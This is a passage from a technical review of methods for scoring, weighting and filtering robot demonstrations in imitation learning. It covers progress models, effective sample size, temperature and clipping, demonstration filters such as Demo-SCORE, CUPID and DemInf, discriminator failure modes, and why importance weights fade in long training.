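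Grana's rule is lenient towards wasted time. In one of the paper's examples, the robot drops a screw, spends 19 seconds picking up a drill, holding it to the empty hole and putting it back, and then inserts the screw in ten seconds. Progress on the subtask falls to zero at the drop and stays there until the robot recovers the screw. If the model predicted progress perfectly, the 19 seconds with the drill would get a weight of 0.5 because progress doesn't change. The successful recovery would also get 0.5, because it is slightly too slow for full weight. Only the single step where the screw falls would get 0. Real predictions fluctuate, so the actual weights would differ, but setting the lower threshold at or just above zero would target the wasted time more directly.

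### What the annotation costs

A trained progress model can score any number of demonstrations without further labels, but training it takes human work, and the amount varies greatly. In a study with 12 annotators, Cao and colleagues measured 1.1 minutes of work per minute of video for marking subtask boundaries, 1.5 for marking both boundaries and stretches of poor execution, and 2.6 for giving numerical progress scores. Reviewers accepted 76% of the numerical annotations without revision, compared with 90% of those marking both boundaries and poor execution. The estimates for SARM and Grana below use these rates, and the SARM estimate assumes two-minute trajectories.

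| Method | Annotation for the score | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | Subtask boundaries in 700 trajectories | 26 hours |
| ReTVL | Outcomes and starts of corrections in 30 trajectories per task | 21 minutes per task |
| Grana | Boundaries, execution quality and outcomes in 100 trajectories per task | 7.5 to 12.5 hours per task |
| CSDW | None, but the recording must include commands | None |

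For SARM, 26 hours is a modest addition to 200 hours of demonstrations. Grana's ratio is less favourable, because its model learned from 100 annotated trajectories of each task, after pretraining on 200 other tasks, to weight 32 trajectories in each round. If some of the 100 were good demonstrations, adding them to the unweighted policy's data might have helped more than weighting did. The extra effort makes more sense if the team keeps collecting data on the same task.

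ReTVL requires little annotation. Three annotators placed the start of a correction within 0.19 seconds of one another on average, but differed by 0.51 seconds on when the trouble began and 0.66 seconds on when the recovery was complete.

Some systems try to reuse or avoid the labels. *SARM2* (2026) covers many tasks with one shared vocabulary of basic actions, though a different type of robot requires a new vocabulary and retraining. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* does not use a learned reward model. It builds a graph from the data and weights each chunk by how much it reduces the minimum number of steps left.

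### How the model's errors reach the weights

Because the weights depend on changes in progress, a model that always predicts 0.1 too much gives the same weights as a perfect one. Errors that vary from frame to frame do not cancel, and they matter most when the frames are close together. On the nine-step airplane task, Grana gives full weight to a rise of only 0.0004 between two frames, so a slight flicker in the prediction can change the weight. SARM's 25-action chunks are less sensitive to flicker but spread large errors further. If the model mistakes the current subtask for the next one during one second, about 25 chunks get too much weight as the prediction jumps up, and another 25 get none as it falls back.

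The T-shirt experiment shows how much inaccurate progress estimates can hurt the policy. ReWiND and SARM supplied weights for the same data under the same rule, and the policy folded 3 of 12 crumpled shirts with ReWiND's weights and 8 of 12 with SARM's. In a separate check, SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 robot runs as successful, partly successful or failed, and ReWiND 27. ReWiND gave a high score to a run that ended with an unfolded shirt in the corner where the folded one should go. In the Grana experiment, SARM2's weights did no better than equal weights, and its error in predicting progress was about 1.5 to 1.8 times Grana's.

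A progress model can also make accurate predictions on clean demonstrations and still miss mistakes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* compared four models on clean demonstrations, and the predictions of Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, had the highest rank correlation with elapsed time (0.994). Yet Robometer gave a positive weight to 90% of the chunks that annotators had marked as harmful, compared with 21% for ReTVL. A high correlation with elapsed time doesn't show that a model can detect mistakes, because a clock would have a perfect correlation and detect none. Before training a policy, a team can mark the mistakes and recoveries in about twenty demonstrations that the progress model has not seen, and compare the weights that each kind of chunk receives.

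## Turning scores into weights

The methods described so far score each sample, chunk or trajectory by, for example, confidence, resemblance to the expert or gain in progress. A rule then converts the score into a weight, and different rules can produce quite different policies from the same scores. A hard filter gives weight 1 to everything above a threshold and 0 to the rest. A soft rule increases the weight smoothly with the score, most often as w = exp(score/λ), where the temperature λ sets how steeply the weight rises. Some rules lie in between, such as Grana's three levels.

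### How much data the weights leave

Uneven weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much smaller:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If k samples have weight 1 and the rest have 0, the ESS is k²/k = k. If one sample has nearly all the weight, the ESS is close to 1. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the sample losses are independent and all have variance v, whatever their weights, then the weighted average Σwℓ/Σw has variance v · Σw²/(Σw)², or v/ESS, the same as a plain average over ESS samples.

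Consecutive steps of a robot trajectory are strongly correlated, so an effective sample size (ESS) of 1,500 greatly overstates the amount of independent data if all the samples come from three recordings. Summing the weights within each trajectory and applying the ESS formula to those totals gives a more realistic estimate.

With exponential weights, the ESS depends on how widely the scores vary compared with λ. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The average weight is then exp(m/λ + s²/2λ²), and the average squared weight is exp(2m/λ + 2s²/λ²). In a large dataset, the ESS as a fraction of all samples is the square of the first divided by the second:

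effective fraction = exp(−(s/λ)²)

| s/λ | Effective fraction | Weight held by the top 1% of samples | Effective fraction with clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 3% | 79% |
| 1 | 37% | 9% | 45% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 75% | 6% |

A temperature copied from another paper will therefore have a different effect unless the scores have the same spread. To get an effective fraction f of the data, a team can set λ = s/√(ln(1/f)). For half the data, λ is about 1.2s. The formula is only a guide, because real scores are rarely normal and small datasets usually lack the extreme scores that dominate the averages. For 1,000 samples at s/λ = 3, it gives an ESS of 0.12, although the ESS can never be below 1. Computing the ESS from the actual weights is safer.

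### Clipping and normalising

Clipping limits the influence of extreme scores. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) clips sample scores to between the 1st and 99th percentiles before averaging them over each trajectory. The last column of the table applies the same clip before the exponential. At s/λ = 2, this raises the effective fraction from 1.8% to 13%. It also introduces some bias, because the highest-scoring 1% of samples now share one weight, which is lower than the rule would otherwise give them. That bias is useful if the highest scores are mostly errors, such as glitches in a progress model. Clipping does not make up for a temperature that is far too low, since at s/λ = 3 the effective fraction is still only 6%.

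Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the ESS unchanged but changes the size of the training steps. If the scores average zero, the mean of exp(score/λ) is exp(½(s/λ)²), which is 1.6 at s/λ = 1 and 7.4 at s/λ = 2. In plain gradient descent, halving λ from s to s/2 therefore multiplies the learning rate by about 4.5. An experiment that compares temperatures would then change both the temperature and the learning rate, and Li and colleagues acknowledged the same flaw, changing two things at once, in their test of CSDW. Dividing all the weights by their mean prevents this. The optimiser Adam rescales gradients, so a constant factor mostly cancels, but it still changes the balance between the weighted term and any others in the loss.

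If weights are divided by their mean, that mean should be taken over the whole dataset rather than over each training batch. Suppose one batch contains only poor samples with weight 0.1 and another only good samples with weight 1. Dividing the weights in each batch by that batch's mean weight gives every sample a weight of 1, which undoes the weighting. Large random batches rarely differ this much, but small ones can.

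Even when the weights have a mean of 1, a sample with weight 40 causes a large step whenever it comes up. Drawing samples in proportion to their weights and leaving the loss unweighted gives the same objective on average, but spreads that sample's effect over many smaller steps.

### A filter and soft weights on ten demonstrations

Suppose a team has ten equally long demonstrations of putting a cup on a shelf. In eight of them the cup starts upright, and their scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The two that score 0.3 and 0.2 are clumsy. In the other two demonstrations the cup starts on its side. Both are competent but slow, so they score only 0.5 and 0.4.

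| Rule | ESS | Weight on the fallen cup | Weight on clumsy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Keep scores above 0.55 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Keep scores above 0.45 | 7 | 14% | 0% |
| Keep scores above 0.35 | 8 | 25% | 0% |
| exp(score/0.5) | 8.5 | 13% | 9% |
| exp(score/0.25) | 6.4 | 7% | 3% |
| exp(score/0.1) | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| exp(score/0.1), scores capped at 0.7 | 6.0 | 3% | 0.4% |

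A threshold of 0.35 works best, but only someone who already knew which demonstrations were clumsy would choose it. At 0.55, the training data contains no examples of a fallen cup. Soft weights keep some examples of every state. A policy stored as a table would learn from them at any positive weight, but a neural network may learn little about the fallen cup if those examples carry 7% of the weight, and almost nothing if they carry 0.8%.

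The filter is also more sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the rater had scored both fallen-cup demonstrations 0.1 lower, their share would drop from 14% to zero under the 0.45 threshold, but only from 7% to 5% with soft weights at λ = 0.25. The filter at 0.55 and the soft weights at λ = 0.25 have about the same ESS, so their estimates should be about equally noisy. However, the filter removes a starting position from the training data, while the soft weights keep a little clumsy behavior in it.

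Whether confidence weighting or filtering is more biased depends on what the scores mean. In the earlier example with 30 good and 70 bad actions, confidence weighting gave the good action a share of 79%, whereas a filter at 0.5 would give it 100%. The filter's result is biased if the scores are true probabilities, but correct if the rater merely understated their certainty. Confidence weighting therefore makes more sense when the scores are true probabilities, and filtering when they can only rank the data.

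### Three ways to decide what to remove

Much recent work on curating robot demonstrations uses hard filters. *Demo-SCORE*, the method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, trains a policy on all the demonstrations, saves several copies of it during training and runs each one. For each copy except the last, it trains a small classifier on that copy's runs to predict success from the robot's state. It then uses the last copy's runs to pick the best classifier. Demo-SCORE keeps a demonstration if the classifier's average output over it is higher than the average over the classifier's training runs, so the threshold needs no tuning.

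One test was a simulated task of putting a square nut on a peg, using data from a skilled person and one or two scripted policies in six different proportions. Filtering removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations and raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Without checking the classifier on a different copy's runs, the average fell to 88.5%. On four tasks with a real robot, filtering raised the success rate by an average of almost 30 percentage points. The researchers warn that filtering may narrow the range of states the policy can handle, and recommend Demo-SCORE for the final stage of training rather than for pretraining.

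A state classifier can blame the wrong thing, however. If the robot fails whenever another book lies on top of the one it should pull out, the classifier may mark down every demonstration with a stacked book, including those that show how to deal with it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, try to measure instead how each demonstration affected the policy. Their score is the derivative of the policy's expected return J with respect to the demonstration's weight:

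influence = −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ℓ is the loss on the demonstration and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. CAIL uses a similar dot product, but H⁻¹ approximates how the policy would change if it were retrained to convergence rather than for a single step. To estimate ∇J, Agia and colleagues run the policy and count each success as +1 and each failure as −1. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.

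Since the score is a derivative with respect to a weight, one could use it to adjust weights gradually, but CUPID only uses it to rank the demonstrations and keep the best ones. Agia and colleagues point out that a correct ranking takes far fewer runs than precise scores. Their rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. The team still has to choose how many demonstrations to keep.

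That choice depended heavily on the task. On the robomimic benchmark, about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at placing the square nut. Filtering helped most on a task that requires two arms to work together precisely. Filtering by the benchmark's own quality labels lowered success on two of the three tasks, so even a perfect measure of quality as people judge it would have been a poor guide to what to discard.

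CUPID's clearest success was with a real robot that had to move a box under a shelf. There were 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of picking it up first. Agia and colleagues then changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The unfiltered policy always slid the box and always failed, and CUPID raised its success rate to 84–88%. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used here because it needs some successful runs. In the other real-robot tests, their version of Demo-SCORE had only 25 runs from a single copy of the policy. The comparison probably understates what Demo-SCORE can do, because this version lacked the check between copies that added about six points in Demo-SCORE's own tests.

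The method of Hejna and colleagues, DemInf, needs neither labels nor runs. It scores demonstrations by their contribution to the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

The first term is the entropy, or variety, of the actions overall, and the second is the variety that remains once the state is known. A high score means the actions are varied but predictable from the state. DemInf compresses states and actions into a few numbers each and estimates both terms from the distances between neighbouring samples.

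Hejna and colleagues filter whole trajectories because the most important moments are often the least predictable. In good demonstrations of the nut task, the scores were lowest while the gripper was closing on the nut. A filter on single samples would remove the grasp and keep the easy approach to the nut, and soft weights on single samples would cause the same problem to a lesser degree. DemInf may also favour demonstrators who take long pauses, because standing still is very predictable.

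On a simulated task of moving a can, a policy trained on data filtered with DemInf beat one trained on all the data by more than 10 points. On a real task of putting a pen in a cup, half of the 60 demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, yet training on all of them worked slightly better than training on the half that DemInf scored highest. Training on a random half did much worse than either, so DemInf had selected better demonstrations, but their quality didn't fully make up for the smaller amount of data.

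DemInf also improved results on the nut task, where Agia and colleagues found that removing demonstrations almost always hurt performance. Both studies used robomimic data from several operators. Hejna and colleagues trained a fairly simple network on camera images when they tested DemInf. Agia and colleagues started from about two thirds of the demonstrations and trained diffusion policies, which represent varied behaviour better, on exact object positions. So a filter that helps one type of policy may hurt another, even on the same task.

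### Little direct evidence on filters against soft weights

These studies mainly compare filters with each other or with no filter, not with soft weights computed from the same scores. The Demo-SCORE experiments include one soft rule, which gives demonstrations more weight when the policy's loss on them is low. It reached 79.2% on the peg task, no better than equal weights. But its scores came from a different source than Demo-SCORE's, so the lack of improvement may be due to the scores rather than the soft weighting.

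The test by Bu and colleagues with a simulated robot arm comes closer. They filtered moves by an angle, then weighted the remaining moves by the same angle. The weighting added about 31 points to the success rate, though the angle already contained much of the solution to the task. A team can compare filtering with soft weighting on its own scores by training one policy with each. If the filter keeps as many samples as the ESS of the soft weights, both policies train on the same effective amount of data.

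### Keeping the good parts of bad demonstrations

Filtering whole demonstrations is most wasteful when a long demonstration contains only one mistake. *Good in Bad (GiB)* filters subtasks, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer. It first learns a weight near 0 or 1 for each demonstration, favouring those that agree with the majority in their actions, path and end state. It then fits a normal distribution to the learned features of each subtask, using only the demonstrations with weight 1. Finally, it measures how far every subtask in the dataset lies from its distribution, including subtasks in demonstrations marked as bad, and removes a preset number of the furthest.

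The data for four simulated tasks combined demonstrations from an expert with those from five people without technical backgrounds, who made their mistakes naturally. The policy succeeded in 73% of attempts on average, compared with 65% without filtering and 71% when the first stage alone was used to remove whole demonstrations. Filtering subtasks therefore helped only slightly.

The difference looked much larger on a real robot that put a toy vegetable in a drawer and closed it. With 40 good demonstrations and 20 bad ones, GiB completed the task in 70% of 40 attempts, compared with 45% for the whole-demonstration filter. But the policy trained on only the 40 good demonstrations succeeded in 15%, the same as with all the data. It is hard to see why removing exactly the bad demonstrations would work so much worse than a filter that also removes whole demonstrations. Two of the researchers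 also recorded the bad demonstrations by imitating common mistakes, so this result needs repeating with real users.

GiB still depends on a threshold. On one simulated task, the success rate peaked when GiB removed 40 subtasks. GiB also assumes that most demonstrations are good and that they all have the same sequence of subtasks. The second assumption fails when someone drops an object and goes back for it.

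### When one number is too little

A weight controls how strongly the policy copies a sample, but not which aspects of the sample it copies. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that a single number loses too much information, so they use sentences instead. Each sentence describes how far the task has advanced, whether the action is good and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to produce these sentences from states and actions, using both good and bad demonstrations. The policy then learns from the expert data with an additional loss, which penalises any action for which the language model assigns the expert's sentence a lower probability than it does for the expert's own action.

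Yang and colleagues also reduced the same sentences to a number or to a set of categories to test whether the words matter. The table shows each version's success rate, averaged over eight simulated tasks.

| Training signal | Cloning | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| With critique as a number | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| With critique as categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
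| With critique as sentences | 79.2% | 82.6% |

The sentences did best, but in cloning, more than half of their lead over categories came from one task, hammering a nail. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used an expert set in which only 23% of the data was expert. On a block-sweeping task, cloning succeeded in 89% of attempts with categories and 72% with sentences. When a stricter filter raised the expert share to 84%, plain cloning beat both, succeeding in 95% of attempts.

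The quality of the sentences mattered more than their form. On a task of putting a lid on a box, cloning succeeded in 80% of attempts when the sentences came from rules hand-written for the task, which used measurements such as the distance to an object. When o4-mini, OpenAI's general-purpose model, wrote the sentences, the rate was 55%, the same as with randomly shuffled sentences or no critique at all. Using a larger language model to learn the sentences helped somewhat. The results support giving a policy more than one number when accurate rules are available, but someone has to write those rules for every task.

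*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) weights each sample differently at different noise levels, a method that works only for diffusion policies. Such a policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, it sees recorded movements with different amounts of noise added and learns to recover the originals. Heavy noise hides the details of a movement, so training at high noise teaches the overall plan, and training at low noise teaches fine motion. Wei and colleagues use the poor data only at noise levels where it resembles the good data, so each sample's weight at a given noise level is still 1 or 0.

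They compared this with training on the good data alone and with giving the whole poor dataset one tuned weight.

| Simulated task | Good data only | One weight for all poor data | Noise-dependent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Planning arm movements | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Sorting blocks by colour | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

The maze data had 50 smooth paths and 5,000 jittery ones. Both ways of using the jittery paths solved the maze, but the policy's movements were twice as jerky with a single weight. No per-sample weight could have prevented this, because the useful route and the harmful jitter occur in the same samples. This is the strongest evidence that one weight per sample is not always enough.

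The block-sorting result is less conclusive. The poor data contained 200 demonstrations with good grasps but placements in the wrong bins. Weighting each sample separately could have kept the grasps and discarded the wrong placements, but Wei and colleagues tested only one weight for the entire dataset. Their baseline also did surprisingly badly, choosing the right bin for only 26% of the blocks it placed. Correct demonstrations had 90% of the weight, so a policy that reproduced the mixture would have chosen the right bin about 90% of the time.

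The method also worked on real robots with data from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings of uneven quality. In a table-cleaning task with 50 good demonstrations, training on the good data alone gave 68.2% task completion, and adding the collection with tuned weights raised this by only 2 to 3 points. Making the use of the collection depend on the noise level improved on the weighted policy by 12%. Each policy had only 20 trials. The method doesn't yet handle poor data whose camera images differ from those of the target task, which limits its use with recordings from other robots.

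Wei and colleagues can find the lowest safe noise level by training a classifier to tell good actions from poor ones after adding noise, and looking for the noise level at which it starts to fail. They tested this on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, with 50 good demonstrations and 2,000 from a different simulator. A single noise level for the whole poor dataset, found by trial and error, gave a success rate of 87.0%. A separate level for each sample, set by the classifier, gave 93.5%. Like a weight, this level is one number per sample, but it determines the noise levels at which the sample is used in training rather than how much the sample counts.

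## How weights collapse or mislead

The training loss is a poor guide to whether weighting works, because it includes the weights. If the weights favour the wrong samples, the loss can fall smoothly while the policy gets worse.

### Too much weight on a few samples

If 100 of 10,000 samples have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.001, the effective sample size is about 121, so training is roughly as noisy as with 121 equally weighted samples. Training may be even noisier if the heavy samples come from the same trajectory. If all 100 come from one of 20 trajectories, adding up the weights within each trajectory gives an effective size of 1.2 trajectories.

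Weights usually collapse because the temperature is too low or the discriminator's outputs sit at their limits. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) weights samples by d/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output, and clips d to between 0.01 and 0.99, so the largest possible weight is 9,801 times the smallest. If d were 0.99 for 100 samples and 0.01 for the other 9,900, the effective sample size would be 102. DWBC's narrower clip, 0.1 to 0.9, would raise it to 486, but the 9,900 low-scoring samples would then have 55% of the total weight instead of 1%.

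In the first example, 53% of batches of 64 samples contain none of the 100 heavy samples, so normalising the weights within each batch would cut the heavy samples' share of the training from 91% to about 45%. The effective size doesn't show this problem, because a batch of 64 equally poor samples has an effective size of 64. Recording the total weight of each batch as well helps to detect it.

A typical symptom is that loss keeps falling on the heavily weighted samples while it rises on good held-out demonstrations. A team can test for this by removing the trajectory with the largest weight and retraining. If the policy changes a lot, it depended on that one trajectory. Raising the temperature or capping the weights spreads them more evenly.

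A small effective sample size can be correct. If only 100 of the samples are good, the weights should concentrate on them, and flattening the weights would give the poor samples more influence. In that case, the team needs more good demonstrations.

### Weights that hardly differ

The opposite failure occurs when the weights are nearly equal, which makes weighted cloning almost the same as plain cloning. In the earlier example with 30 good and 70 bad actions, weights of 1.1 and 0.9 would raise the good action's share only from 30% to 34%. The effective size would be 99 out of 100.

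Weights become nearly equal when the temperature is too high for the spread of the scores, or when a rater gives nearly everything the same score. They can also flatten during training. In adversarial imitation, once the policy matches the demonstrations, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so any weight computed from its output becomes constant. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) suggests that weights learned jointly with a model also lose their influence once they closely follow how hard each sample is to classify. The paper leaves this for further study, and its analysis covers classifiers, not policies.

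The weights can be uneven even when the effective sample size is high. It is 90% of the data both when a filter removes the worst tenth and when all the weights vary by about a third around their mean. A histogram of the weights distinguishes the two cases, since the filter produces one spike at 0 and another at 1.

To find the cause, a team can compare the scores and weights of ten demonstrations known to be good with those of ten known to be poor. If the scores differ but the weights do not, a lower temperature will help. If the scores don't differ either, a lower temperature would only amplify noise, and the team needs better scores. If the weights flattened during training, the team can return to the checkpoint where they best separated the two groups and keep the weights fixed from there.

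### A discriminator that memorises the expert set

Sun, He and colleagues (2023) warn in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* that discriminator-based methods such as DWBC overfit easily, especially when expert data is very limited.

Keeping some expert trajectories out of the discriminator's training makes it possible to check whether it has memorised the rest. Suppose its average output is 0.97 on the expert samples it trained on and 0.2 on the held-out ones. With the weight d/(1 − d), the training samples would count about 130 times as much as equally good held-out samples, and good supplementary samples would get no more weight than the held-out ones. The held-out set should consist of whole trajectories, because neighbouring steps are so similar that a discriminator which has memorised one will usually recognise the next.

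Sun and colleagues' remedy, OILCA, enlarges the expert set with generated samples. It trains a generative model to infer a hidden variable that, together with the state and action, determines the next state. It then takes a state and action from the unlabelled data, combines them with a value of the hidden variable inferred from the expert data, and predicts a new next state. A policy cloned from the original expert set supplies the action for that state. OILCA adds this new state-action pair to the expert set, then trains with DWBC on the enlarged set.

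Sun and colleagues report that OILCA clearly outperformed their baselines on two simulated benchmarks. Its weak point is the cloned policy, which learned from very little data but is used in states the expert may never have visited. If the policy chooses a bad action in such a state, the discriminator learns to treat that action as expert behaviour.

### A supplementary set that is much larger

Supplementary data is cheap, so it often outnumbers expert data many times over. Yoon and Seo analyse what this does to a discriminator whose loss counts every sample in the pooled data equally. If there are β supplementary samples for each expert sample, the best output is

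d(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + β · p_S(x))

where p_E and p_S are again the distributions of expert and supplementary samples. A sample that is equally likely under both should get 0.5, but with β = 100 it gets 0.01. If a tenth of the supplementary set came from the expert, even those samples would get only about 0.09, and a filter that keeps everything above 0.5 would discard them all.

The ratio d/(1 − d) is more robust because it equals p_E/(β · p_S), and the constant β cancels in cloning. But clipping makes β matter again. With β = 100 and a lower limit of 0.01, every sample with p_E/p_S below about 1 gets the same minimum weight, whether it is mediocre or useless.

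Yoon and Seo correct the discriminator with an additional loss, which pulls its output towards a separate estimate of the right value:

average over all samples of [d(x) − q_E(x)/(q_E(x) + q_S(x))]²

Here q_E and q_S are estimates of p_E and p_S. The estimate q_E is the probability of the action under a policy cloned from the expert set alone, multiplied by the density of the state under a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the expert's states. The estimate q_S is computed in the same way from the supplementary set. Neither estimate depends on the size of its set, so the imbalance does not distort the target. The coefficient on the extra loss is 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then declines to about 0.08 by step 100,000.

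They added this regulariser to WBCU, Li and colleagues' density-ratio method, and tested it with 10,000 expert demonstrations. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Robot | Without the regulariser | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| Average | 76.2 | 80.7 |

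The gain of 3 to 6 points is consistent, but the correction for imbalance probably doesn't explain it. Under the paper's condition for the best output, a coefficient of 1 would raise d only from 0.01 to about 0.06 in the example with β = 100, still far from 0.5. The loss that Yoon and Seo give for their method also averages over the two sets separately, so β is already 1. Any team can average this way, or draw equal numbers of samples from each set, without estimating densities.

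The regulariser more likely helps by making memorisation harder and by guiding the discriminator early in training, when Yoon and Seo also expect it to help most. Their listed discriminator settings do not include the gradient penalty that made a large difference in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the regulariser and the penalty may have overlapping effects.

The paper's formula multiplies the loss on each supplementary sample by p_S/p_E. Taken literally, this makes d/(1 − d) equal to the square of the density ratio, although the paper gives the plain ratio as the result. If someone copied the formula as written, a sample that should count ten times as much as another would count a hundred times as much.

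### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two sets, and quality is only one possible difference. The expert may have worked in another room, with the camera at a slightly different angle, or may have a habit of approaching objects from the left. The discriminator can also tell the sets apart by the phase of the task, as in Xu and colleagues' example of an expert set that contains only the ends of trajectories.

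The harm from a misleading cue depends on whether the cue belongs to the state or the action. Camera angle and task phase belong to the state, so they scale the weights of all actions in that state by about the same factor. The factor cancels in a tabular policy, which fits each state separately. A neural network shares parameters across states, so if later phases get higher weights, it would learn the end of the task well and neglect the approach. An operator's habits are part of the action, so even a tabular policy would copy them.

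Clipping can make a state cue more harmful. Suppose a state is 1,000 times as common in the supplementary set as in the expert set. The expert is five times as likely as the other demonstrators to take the good action there, and a fifth as likely to take the bad one. The density ratios are 0.005 and 0.0002, so the good action should count 25 times as much as the bad one. Yoon and Seo's clip keeps every weight at or above 0.0101, so both actions get that weight and the policy clones the supplementary data in that state. Their method assumes that supplementary demonstrations visit states the expert never reached, where this is most likely to happen.

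A discriminator that is too accurate is one warning sign. Suppose a tenth of the supplementary set is as good as the expert data. A discriminator that judges only quality cannot tell that tenth from the expert set, so its accuracy on new samples drawn equally from both sets is at most 95%. One that reaches 99% must be using some other difference between the sets. In general, the limit is 1 − η/2, where η is the fraction of the supplementary set that is as good as the expert data.

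For a more direct test, the team can swap the conditions by recording a few good demonstrations with the supplementary set's camera and a few poor ones with the expert set's, then checking whether the weights follow the quality or the camera. It can swap operators in the same way. To check whether the weights depend on the phase of the task, it is usually enough to compare the average weight of good demonstrations at the beginning, middle and end.

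The best remedy is to record both sets of demonstrations under the same conditions. If it is too late for that, the team can crop the background, give the discriminator object positions instead of images, or compare only samples from the same phase. DWBC also gives the discriminator the policy's probability of the action, but this doesn't stop it from relying on phase. Xu and colleagues argue that a discriminator that is wrong early in training will correct itself, and that clipping protects the expert's weights in the meantime. That may be true of random early errors, but relying on a difference in camera angle lowers the discriminator's loss throughout training, so further training won't correct it.

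### Correct weights that lose their effect

Even perfect weights matter only while the policy cannot fit every sample. Suppose the data contain two nearly identical states, one with a good steering command of +1 and a weight of 0.9, the other with a bad command of −1 and a weight of 0.1. A policy that can't distinguish the states settles on the weighted average, 0.8. A large network can distinguish them and fit both commands. In the simplest case, with a squared loss and a separate parameter for each state, both starting at 0, the outputs develop like this:

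| Training time (learning rate × steps) | Output in the good sample's state | Output in the bad sample's state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| 50 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

The weights change how fast the policy learns each command, but in the end it learns both.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights on image classifiers fades with training. They trained a network to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weight ratios made no visible difference. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on an image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed.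 These figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some noise.

The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label. This case is closest to mixed-quality demonstrations, because the network fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones. A language model they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication with toy data and images, reached the same conclusion.

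In classifiers, the loss function explains why weights can lose their effect. Once a network classifies every training sample correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making its outputs larger. The samples closest to the boundary then dominate the loss, and the boundary moves to where it is farthest from them. Giving a sample a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times, and copies of a sample don't move that boundary.

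Xu, Ye and Ruan proved that for linear classifiers, weights change how fast this process converges but not the solution it converges to. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log(t) after t steps, so it takes a million steps to halve the bound reached after a thousand. Because convergence is so slow, weights can matter throughout a training run of ordinary length.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to the squared loss, which cloning uses when the policy is a Gaussian with a fixed spread. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with more parameters than samples, each update moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs. Only one point reachable this way fits all the data, and weighted and unweighted training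 both end there. The result also holds approximately for very wide networks, and for weights that change during training, provided they settle at positive values.

### When the effect comes back

The effect of the weights never disappears if the data contain conflicting actions for the same state. No policy can fit them all, so the weights decide the outcome, as they do for a tabular policy. Xu, Ye and Ruan showed that the weights also permanently shape a linear classifier's solution on any part of the data it can't separate. Robots with cameras and continuous sensors rarely record exactly the same state twice, so a large enough network could avoid the conflict.

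The simplest way to preserve the effect of example weights is to stop training early. Byrd and Lipton's language model took over 100 passes through the data to lose that effect, while fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Zhai and colleagues caution that even with early stopping, reweighting often does not significantly improve on ordinary training in real applications.

Regularisation preserves the effect of the weights only if it stops the network from fitting all the training data. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, but they could not establish why. Zhai and colleagues proved that an L2 penalty too small to noticeably raise the training error leaves the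 model close to the unweighted one. Because the strength of the penalty determines how much the weights count, both are hard to tune.

Removing samples works however long training lasts, because a network can't fit data it isn't trained on. Zhai and colleagues' theorem excludes weights of zero for this reason. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images of one class clearly changed the classifier's predictions, while weighting the remaining images to compensate did not change them back. This favors a hard filter when a large network trains for a long time. It may also help explain why SARM's weights worked so well on T-shirts, since its rule gives a weight of 0 to every chunk that loses progress.

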